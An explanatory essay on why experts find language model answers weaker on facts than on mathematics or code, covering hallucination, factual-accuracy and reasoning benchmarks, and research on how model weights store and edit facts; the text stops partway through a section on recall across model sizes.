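# Why experts find language model answers less convincing: factual accuracy and correct reasoning

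## The experts' complaint and the difference between knowing and reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, solve mathematical problems and write software. Experts often complain that a model's answers about their field are less convincing than its mathematics or code. The reason might lie in the models, in the people judging them, or in both.

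Sam Illingworth, a professor of critical AI literacy at Edinburgh Napier University, gives a recent example in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, posted on 27 November 2026. He describes asking Anthropic's model Claude in April of that year to summarise a research paper he had co-written. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper contains no such number and has nothing to do with memory. For this qualitative study, *Rhyme and reason* (2018), Illingworth and Jack ran poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people with mental health needs and one in Bristol for asylum seekers and refugees, and interpreted the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. The summary also got the year of publication wrong.

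Illingworth caught the invention only because the paper was his. The prose was good, and a figure as exact as 27% looks as if someone has checked it. He adds that this was the best Claude model at the time, and that in his own use invented references have since almost disappeared. He now finds overclaims instead, where the summary of a real source claims more than the source does, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause.

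*When AI tried to summarise my writing*, a post on a University of the West of England blog, describes another academic finding their own work misrepresented. A search engine's AI overview gave broadly accurate title and author details, but the "takeaways" it listed barely reflected the article. Reloading the page produced a different list.

Results in mathematics look very different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model announcement from September 2026, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Comparing one bad summary with one excellent score proves very little, since they come from different models and different months. But experts describe this same contrast, and explaining it takes some background on how a model produces its answers.

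### Training, weights and thinking

A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine which text it produces for a given input. Training sets these weights, starting with pretraining, its first and longest stage. The training program takes passages from an enormous text collection, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program then calculates an error, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 if *p* is 1/2 and about 4.6 if *p* is 1/100. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process.

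It does this many times. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists web pages, software code, licensed datasets, printed texts and text written by other models.

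This procedure does not check whether a passage is true. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the training text has no true-or-false labels, so a model gets as much credit for predicting a false sentence well as for predicting a true one. This does little harm where text follows regular patterns. Models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket open, for example, because the rules for both show up throughout the training text. But a model can't work out a person's birthday from such patterns, and if it hasn't learned the date from a document, it may confidently state a wrong one. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as true a hallucination.

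Pretraining yields a program that continues text. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, usually in three steps. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then train it on preferences, so that it favours the kind of answer that people, or a model standing in for them, rate more highly. Finally, they set it tasks and give it a "verifiable reward" when an automatic check succeeds, for example when its final answer matches the known one or its code passes the tests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, describes the three steps as teaching form, taste and judgment. The preference step can make answers less accurate, because a rater who does not know the subject can reward an answer for sounding right.

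Many current models write a step-by-step text for themselves before they answer. Users once had to ask for this text, called the model's thinking, but developers now train models to produce it, as *From Small to Large* (2026) notes in its account of medical question answering. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes before they respond. Thinking in this sense is different from reasoning, which means reaching an answer through steps that each follow from what came before. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that, in experiments with models whose thinking can be switched on and off, thinking helped even with simple factual questions that have no steps to work through.

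A model can also answer with or without documents. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, and a closed-book question is one put to it without tools or documents. Anthropic (2026) tests its Claude models this way, with factual questions on 41 subjects and no online lookup, and marks each answer as right, wrong or declined. Most everyday products can also find documents and place them in the model's input before it answers, which is called retrieval, or the user can attach a file.

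This matters for the poetry paper, because Illingworth does not say whether he attached it. If he gave only the title, Claude had to rely on whatever it had learned in training about one specialist article, and it filled the gap with a plausible figure, 27%. If he attached the file, Claude had the right text in its input and still wrote something else. Looking the paper up would help with the first failure but not the second.

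### Facts that one must know and answers that one can work out

An answer is factually accurate if its statements match the world or, in a summary, the source document. Its reasoning is correct if each step follows from the question and the steps before it. An answer can have either property without the other. Someone who believes that the 8:30 train leaves at 9:00 can correctly calculate when to leave the house and still miss the train. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, through an invalid step.

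The founding year of a small local museum, for example, cannot be worked out by reasoning. Neither the museum's name nor the town's history contains it. One might narrow the range a little, since few towns had a museum in 1700, but if the date is not in the model's weights or in a document at hand, the model has to guess or decline.

Quite possibly no training document contains the equation 17*x* + 46 = 403, but that hardly matters. Solving it requires knowing the rules of algebra, which appear in countless textbooks and apply to every equation of this form. Subtracting 46 from both sides gives 17*x* = 357, and dividing by 17 gives *x* = 21. The result is also easy to check without looking anything up, because putting 21 back into the left side gives 403. The museum's year has no similar check, so a wrong year looks as good as the right one until somebody finds the museum's records.

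Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They define knowledge retrieval as recalling relevant information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving something by transforming or combining information, through inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing situation. They treat the two as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need some of both.

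Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of the difference between knowing and reasoning inside three small models. They trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from the internal numbers a model had computed from the question, before it wrote any of its answer. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, on a set of science questions that mostly test recall, the classifier beat the strategy of always picking the most common answer letter by 69 percentage points. On a set of mathematics questions, it beat that strategy by only 11 points. This fits the intuition that a remembered fact is available at once, while a derived result has to be worked out during the answer. The support is tentative, though, because the same model's gains on a biomedical test and a logic test were nearly the same, at 22 and 18 points, and Wang and colleagues warn that a simple classifier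 can miss information that is there.

Questions from professional life rarely test only knowledge or only reasoning. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from medical tests. One question is which element poisons livestock that develop "blind staggers". The answer is selenium, and a doctor who does not know that cannot work it out. Another is how best to treat a 45-year-old mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's plowing tractor. He has no history of asthma. He is pale and sweating, with small pupils and wheezing all over his lungs.

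Here the model has to combine several facts to reach the answer. The tractor suggests a farm, and so possible exposure to pesticides. Organophosphate pesticides block the enzyme that clears away a chemical messenger in the nervous system, and the excess causes small pupils, sweating and wheezing. The treatment is atropine, which blocks the messenger's effects, together with pralidoxime, which restores the enzyme. A model can fail because it lacks one of these facts, or because it has them all but focuses on the wheezing and recommends treating the man for asthma. An expert who reads only the final answer may not be able to tell which failure occurred.

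When Thapa and colleagues sorted the questions of 11 biomedical benchmarks by type, they classed only 32.8% as relying on reasoning, and the models they tested did worse on those. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model specialised in medicine, scored 56.9% on the knowledge questions and 44.8% on the reasoning ones. This is evidence against the experts' complaint, but the tractor case suggests why it is hard to interpret. A medical reasoning question usually requires facts as well, so a model has more ways to get it wrong, which is much less true of the equation. The labels are also uncertain, since a medical expert who classified 100 of the questions agreed with the original annotations on 79% of them.

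One way around the problem is to grade the steps of an answer instead of sorting the questions. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) uses two scores: the Knowledge Index measures whether the factual claims in each step agree with outside sources, and Information Gain measures how much each step reduces uncertainty about the final answer. A step can state a false fact and still move the model towards its conclusion, or be true but useless, and a single mark for the final answer can hide either fault.

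### Four explanations for the complaint

There are at least four possible explanations for why experts would find a model weaker in their own fields than in mathematics or code, and several could be true at once.

The most direct explanation is that models are worse at facts than at reasoning. Some published scores support this. Ettinger and colleagues compare ten open models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure people and works. The models score between 36.2 and 96.7 on MATH, but only between 26.7 and 37.2 on PopQA. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2 on MATH, up from its predecessor's 49.2, but 30.9 on PopQA, down from 37.2. So whatever improved the models' mathematics did not similarly improve their factual knowledge. Still, the models differ in many ways besides their mathematical skill, and nobody can say that PopQA questions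 and MATH problems are equally hard. The models would have scored much higher on a hundred questions about capital cities.

Perhaps models make errors in every subject, and experts simply notice more of them. Illingworth says he could not have spotted the 27% from the summary alone if the paper had been someone else's. If this were the whole explanation, a historian and a chemist would each complain about their own subject and be impressed by the other's, a habit that the novelist Michael Crichton, writing about newspapers, called Gell-Mann amnesia. But mathematicians and programmers should then complain just as loudly, because mathematicians are good at finding errors and a program with a bug often fails when someone runs it.

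Experts may also ask harder questions. A patient might ask what a drug is for, while a pharmacologist might ask about an interaction that few papers discuss, most of them incorrectly. The pharmacologist could then come away with a worse impression of the model, even if it would answer any given question equally reliably for both of them. One way to test this is to have experts grade answers to the questions laypeople ask in their field.

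Finally, the disagreement may not be about truth. An answer can leave out the main dispute, rely on a poor source or overemphasise a minor point even if every sentence is correct. Illingworth's overclaims are a borderline case. Reporting a correlation as a cause is an error, but promoting a limitation to a key finding is closer to bad judgement about emphasis. Some experts may also mark an answer down because they know a machine wrote it. Hiding the authorship from the graders helps to separate these explanations, since it should reduce the effect of prejudice against machines but not objections to a missing caveat.

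## How accurate models are on facts and on reasoning

The open models that Ettinger and colleagues compared did far better on competition mathematics than on obscure facts. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 score much higher on both, but they still do better on mathematics. The best of them fails about a third of the questions on one demanding factual test, while the top score on research-level mathematics is close to 100%. These scores depend heavily on how people chose the test questions.

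### How AA-Omniscience measures factual accuracy

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. At its launch in November 2025, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

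An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). The system revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular source's wording. It also tested the questions on models from many developers, so that the final set would be hard enough.

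The model under test receives only the topic and the question. Its instructions are to give only the answer, or to say that it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model compares the reply with the reference answer and puts it in one of four classes. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and replying "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

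Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The test has three main measures:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index, now called the net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores the rest, so it runs from −100 to 100.

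Jackson and colleagues included a penalty for wrong answers because a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. But with this penalty, a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the launch results. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25, ahead of one that never answered.

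The marking is also strict. In one example from the grading instructions, the question is which version of NumPy, a Python library, first supported a particular feature. The reference answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" counts as incorrect. An expert might therefore forgive some of the "hallucinations" in the results, but would not forgive the error in another example, a wrong county in a court case.

### What a score of 68% means

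In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing those that models had largely mastered and the 600 it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results board for the new version, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November, 68%, and a net score of 46.

Fable 5.1 answered about 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 46 is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it answered about 68 − 46 = 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, is therefore about 22/32, or 69%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.

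Of the 90 questions to which the model gave a definite right or wrong answer, it got 24% wrong, so its hallucination rate of 69% does not mean that most of what it states is false. The 24% figure is closer to what a user experiences, because a user sees the answers and doesn't know which questions the model was unable to answer, but it is still high for a model that was allowed to decline.

Gemini 4 Carbon has lower accuracy but a higher net score (54), and its hallucination rate is 11%. The formulas imply that it answers about 59 of every 100 questions correctly and about 5 incorrectly. The table compares these two models with two from the launch results. The last column excludes partial answers and questions the model declined.

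| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

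*Calculated from two published figures for each model. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 4%. It is not among the top three for net score, so its net score is at most 46, which by the formulas limits its accuracy to about 49%. If it got 48 questions in 100 right, it would have got about 2 wrong and declined or partly answered the other 50. Its net score would then be 46, the same as Fable 5.1's, but Fable 5.1 would give 20 more correct answers and 20 more false ones per hundred questions. Someone who can check each answer might prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who can't would probably be better off with Argon.

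### Progress since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the AA-Omniscience test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

On the original questions, the best accuracy has since risen 17 points, from 39% to 56%, which Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The 68% is not directly comparable because it comes from a revised set of questions. Artificial Analysis finds that most models score lower on the revised set, which lacks the questions they had mastered, so the 68% probably reflects further improvement, though correcting the faulty questions may also have raised scores a little.

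The same board shows that a model can give fewer wrong answers without recalling more facts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 56% accuracy and a net score of 16, so it got about 40% of the questions wrong. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had almost the same accuracy, 55%, but a net score of 33, so it got about 22% wrong. When the newer model lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one much less often.

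### Facts about law, medicine and software

No model was the most reliable in every field at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, in software engineering and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Some models ranked much higher in one field than they did overall. Jackson and colleagues point out that Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A doctor and a lawyer could therefore reasonably form different opinions of the same model.

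These results do not show that models know more about one field than another. The published comparison colours each domain separately, from green for the best model to red for the worst, so a domain in which every model did badly would still have a green cell. Lawyers can use the comparison to choose a model, but not to judge whether they have more reason to complain than programmers do.

The software questions test knowledge of facts about software, not the ability to write it. One is about which type of error JavaScript produces when a program misuses the `delete` operator in a particular way, and the NumPy question above is about a version number. A programmer could answer the first by running a line of code, but would normally look up the second in the release notes.

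When people praise a model's code, they are mostly praising something that AA-Omniscience does not measure. A model that gives the wrong version number when asked may still write a good program, especially if it can run the program and read the error message. The difference experts notice between their own field and software may arise partly because they ask for facts in their field and for a working product in software.

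### Scores on mathematics, physics and code

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research mathematics, OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored about 20 points lower on the factual questions in AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2026) includes Astra in an overall ranking that uses AA-Omniscience, but Claude models took the top three places for accuracy on that test, the third with 66%. Astra therefore answered at most about 66% of the factual questions correctly, over 30 points below its mathematics score.

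FrontierMath checks only the final answer, and an invalid step can still lead to the right one, as with the pupil's 16/64. But a model is very unlikely to answer nearly every research-level problem correctly by such accidents.

Results in physics are similar. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a well-defined answer. The problems were unpublished, so the model cannot have remembered the answers from its training text. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got the final answer right on 49. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

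The corrections also matter for factual tests, because their reference answers can be wrong too, and a date such as the museum's founding year has no steps to check for the mistake.

Fable 5.1 scores higher on facts than on two coding benchmarks, so models are not simply strong at reasoning and weak at facts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult tasks such as system administration and training models, OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. On the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, which tests whether a change to real software is good enough for its maintainers to accept, Astra scores 53.3% and Fable 5.1 scores 50.9%. These results don't show that Fable 5.1 is worse at programming than at recalling facts, because the coding tasks are long and have demanding standards. On Terminal-Bench, for example, a solution fails if it fails any of the task's tests.

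Models also make mistakes on questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from leading developers 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently, on repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Some fall is inevitable, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each attempt would succeed four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The result is also weaker evidence about reasoning in text, because 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing what was in an image. Still, it shows that models with an excellent average can make errors on questions that anyone can check.

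### Proofs that a computer can check

Proofs are stronger evidence of correct reasoning than final answers, because every step has to hold. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so persuasive prose has no effect on the result. People still need to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, but this takes much less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

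Kelly and colleagues mention two such results from 2026, both on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. One is a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The other, which they describe only as reported, is Levent Alpöge's formalisation in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

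A third result concerns the gaps between primes. Primes tend to lie further apart as numbers grow, but mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that number to 240, and OpenAI says Astra has since helped reduce it to 186. The new bound cannot have come from the training text, because it did not exist yet.

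Three successes could be exceptions, so it helps to count successes on a fixed list of problems. The LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

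This is overwhelming evidence that AI systems can reason correctly at the highest level, but it doesn't show how often they do. A system may produce many failed arguments before one passes the checker, and the public sees only that one. An expert who asks a chatbot about medieval trade usually gets its first attempt, which no program can check. Filtering out failed attempts may account for some of the gap between a model's performance in mathematics and in history, although TheoPhysEval suggests that it is far from the whole explanation.

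### Why the scores are hard to compare

A model's score on a test depends on which questions the test's makers keep. CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, has 70 problems. Artificial Analysis now uses a hard subset of 40, which leaves out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the rest would score 71% on the full set and 50% on the subset.

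AA-Omniscience has gone through this kind of selection twice, first when its makers tried the questions on existing models and again in 2026 when they removed questions that models had mastered. Models are therefore bound to do worse on it than on the facts people ordinarily ask about. Claude Fable 5.1's 22% rate of wrong answers fairly measures how it handles difficult, specialised facts without help, but does not estimate how often it is wrong in conversation.

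AA-Omniscience also bans tools, but a professional who wants the heating value of coke can let the model search for it, which changes both the number and the kind of errors. The benchmark draws its questions from authoritative sources and requires a single correct answer. This makes the marking reliable but leaves out the cases that experts may care about most, where the sources disagree or most of them are poor. The questions are all in English, and many come from British or American sources.

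The two kinds of test have no common scale of difficulty. Time can't serve as one, even though a FrontierMath problem would take a mathematician longer than an AA-Omniscience question, because extra time doesn't help a person who doesn't know the county in an Arkansas court case.

Comparing how models rank on each kind of test partly avoids the problem that some tests are harder than others. In November 2025, the models that were best at reasoning often weren't the best at recalling facts. Jackson and colleagues compared AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall, with a broad index made up largely of reasoning, science and coding tests. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, because they gave so many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 405B, which ranked well below the leaders on many tests, did well on AA-Omniscience. This supports the idea that a model can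 be good at solving problems and still be unreliable on facts, but it doesn't establish that models in general are worse at facts.

The closest thing to a like-for-like test of reasoning and knowledge is HLE-Diamond, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI's cleaned-up version of a difficult academic test called Humanity's Last Exam. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis gives models all 1,000 without tools, marks them in the same way and scores each half separately. Only the separate scores are relevant to the experts' complaint. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score of 68% in October 2026, for example, could come from 68% on both halves or from 86% on reasoning and 50% on knowledge.

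Separate scores for factual and reasoning questions would still need careful reading because of how the questions were chosen. The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity’s last exam, the test that modern AI still struggles to pass* explains that the makers of the original test tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. The models of that time therefore got both kinds of question wrong. If today's models do better on the reasoning questions, the most likely explanation is that reasoning has improved faster since then, which would fit the rise in mathematics scores. But a pharmacologist could not use the scores to work out how often a model gets an ordinary question about drugs wrong, or whether it does better on an ordinary calculation.

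## How a model's weights store facts

Suppose a small local museum dates from 1974, and a few web pages in the training text give its name followed by the words "opened in 1974". No model can work out the year by reasoning. For a model to give it from its weights alone, training has to connect the museum with 1974, and later training has to leave that connection intact.

### From a sentence to a change in the weights

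Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately. After several layers, the vector for the word "in" can reflect the museum's name and the fact that the sentence is about its opening.

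If the model can predict only that a year comes next, it might give 1974 a probability of 1/500, for an error of about 6.2. The training program then adjusts the weights so that 1974 becomes a little more probable in this context. But training on passages about other museums and years soon changes many of the same weights, so a fact usually has to appear repeatedly in the training text for the model to learn it.

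An influential account of what these adjustments build is *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Mor Geva and colleagues. If one leaves out some constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

Here *x* is the incoming vector, and *K* and *V* are tables of weights. Each row of *K* is a "key", and the same row of *V* holds its "value". The layer multiplies *x* by every key to get a score for how well they match. The function *f* typically sets negative scores to zero. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its score, and passes on the result.

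Suppose one key matches the museum's name with a score of 4, another matches openings in general with 0.5, and a third, for football, scores −2. The third contributes nothing, so the output is 4 times the first value plus 0.5 times the second. If the first value makes 1974 more likely and the second makes years in general more likely, 1974 becomes the most probable next token. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) summarises the original finding as keys detecting patterns in the input and values corresponding to probabilities over the vocabulary.

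Real layers are more complicated than this. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer typically has four times as many keys as the vector has numbers, so a model with vectors of 10,000 numbers would have 40,000 keys in each layer. Many keys can be active at once because their scores don't have to add up to 1, unlike in some earlier designs for neural memories. An answer can therefore draw on many keys, each of which can also contribute to many other answers.

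### Finding and editing a single fact

If facts sit in particular places, it should be possible to find one and change it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng and colleagues, introduced a method for finding them called causal tracing. Researchers first run the model on a prompt it completes correctly and save all the internal vectors. They then run it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which spoils the answer. Finally, they repeat the noisy run many times, restoring a different saved vector each time, and record how much the correct answer recovers. The feed-forward layers that mattered most were the early and middle ones, when processing the last token of the subject's name.

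Meng and colleagues then edited facts with a method called ROME. It treats a table of weights *W* in one feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key vector *k*\* into a value. To change the answer, one finds a new value *v*\* that leads to the desired output and adds a correction Δ to the weights, so that (*W* + Δ)*k*\* ≈ *v*\*. The simplest correction that works is

Δ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*k*\*ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*k*\*)

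Multiplying Δ by *k*\* gives exactly the difference between the new value and the old one. Multiplying it by a vector at right angles to *k*\* gives zero, so facts with very different keys stay unchanged. The full method also accounts for which other keys are common, to disturb them less. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of editing a model's stored facts to make Emmanuel Macron the president of England, and applies the same method to a model that is not a transformer.

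After a good edit to the museum's year, the model should give the new year even when the question is rephrased, and its answers about the museum in the next town should not change. Ordinary retraining on the new fact made GPT-J always produce the new answer, but it also made nearly 90% of the answers about similar subjects wrong. ROME did well on both rephrased questions and similar subjects, and it worked best in the middle layers, which causal tracing had pointed to. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where and how models store facts.

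This conclusion now looks too strong. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that editing layers other than those identified by causal tracing can change a fact, and that the tracing results don't help to choose the best layer to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the original fact was stored in the edited layer.

Attention layers can store facts too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models with no feed-forward layers. After enough repetition, these models stored about as much per weight as ordinary ones. With a tenth of the repetition, they stored less than ordinary ones by a factor of more than 1.5. So feed-forward layers seem to make facts easier to learn, but the museum's year is probably spread over many weights in several layers.

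### How many facts fit

Researchers can measure how many bits of information a model stores without knowing where it stores them. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A founding year that is equally likely to be any of 500 years carries log₂ 500 bits, or about 9.

Allen-Zhu and Li invented people at random so they would know exactly how much there was to learn. Each person has a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations. A person's details therefore carry 47.6 bits, of which the birth date accounts for 16 and the gender for one. The biographies also name the city where each person works, but the employer determines that city, so it adds no bits.

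The next step was to train models from scratch on these biographies and add up their errors on the tokens that state facts, ignoring filler such as "received mentorship and guidance". A model that gives the correct birth date a probability of 1/2 is one bit short, so it gets credit for 15 of the 16 bits. The number of bits stored per parameter (another word for a weight) is

*R* = [*N* log₂(*N*₀ / *e*^*p*₁) + *N* log₂(*S*₀ / *e*^*p*₂)] / *P*

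where *N* is the number of people, *N*₀ the number of possible names (160 million), *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of details, and *P* the number of parameters. The model's average errors on a name and on a set of details are *p*₁ and *p*₂. With no errors on the details, the second term is 47.6 bits per person. With pure guessing among the possible combinations, it is zero.

The best result for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters was consistently at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. This held for deep and shallow models and for different kinds of invented data. Rounding each trained parameter to 8 bits made no real difference to capacity, but rounding to 4 bits more than halved it.

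A model reached 2 bits, however, only after 1,000 exposures to each fact. After 100 exposures, it reached about 1 bit. Any statement of the fact counts as an exposure, whatever the wording, so a single pass through the internet could include a million exposures to the capital of the United States and two to the year the museum opened.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different method and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Because random sequences have no patterns, a model can predict them only by memorising them. To measure how much a model had memorised, they calculated how many bits were still needed to reproduce the sequences with the model's help, and subtracted this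 from the total. As they added sequences, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the model's size. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

The two figures measure somewhat different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and facts, although their models also have to learn the sentences around them. Morris and colleagues count every bit of a random sequence. By either measure, a model seems to store a few bits per parameter. Both teams tested models far smaller than today's largest, so applying their results to the largest models is an extrapolation.

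At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. A set of personal details takes 47.6 bits, not counting the name, so the model could hold about 42 billion sets, roughly five for every person alive. At 1 bit per parameter it could hold about 21 billion, and at 3.6 bits about 76 billion. The model would also have ample room for the opening year of every museum in the world.

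But a model with room for a fact may still not learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biography has about 50 words. Showing a model 42 billion such biographies 1,000 times each would take over 2,000 trillion words, more than 300 times the 5.9 trillion tokens used for the main training of the largest Olmo 3 model. Real training text also repeats some facts far more often than others, and much of it contains few facts worth keeping. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing in such junk makes a model store far fewer useful facts.

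A model also needs its weights for grammar, programming and everything else it does. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random tokens, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly replaced them with patterns that apply to many passages. This reduces the average error, but it makes the model less likely to store a fact that appears in only three documents and follows no pattern. Even when a model has stored a fact, it may not produce it when asked.

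### Why rare facts are lost

How often people write about things tends to follow a power law. In its simplest form, known as Zipf's law, the number of mentions is inversely proportional to rank. If the best-known museum appears in a million training documents, the 1,000th best-known appears in about 1,000 and the 100,000th in about ten. A model that needed 100 documents to learn about a museum would cover the top 10,000, while one that needed only ten would cover the top 100,000.

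Even fewer documents give the year a museum opened. If one in 50 documents about a museum gives the year, then only two of the 100 documents about the 10,000th museum state when it opened.

Early models showed this effect. For *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), Heinzerling and Inui trained models to memorise millions of statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In one test, most errors involved people, places and things with a median of three mentions, while most correct answers involved ones with more than 100. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues linked quiz questions to the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents, so going from 10 to 100 documents helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

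Accuracy on rare facts also rose with the logarithm of model size. Within one family of models, BLOOM, a straight line fitted to this relationship accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). This is what one would expect if larger models can learn a fact from fewer mentions. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each equal gain in accuracy requires a model several times larger.

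### Recall across models of different sizes

The most extensive recent test of this pattern is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, which put 1,400 factual questions to 201 models. The first version appeared in April 2026, and a revision covers models released up to June. The largest group of questions, 557, comes from Wikidata and includes many founding years. Another 345 ask about computer scientists. GPT-5 wrote most of the rest, and nearly all of those are easy, because a model can't reliably write questions about facts its weights don't store.

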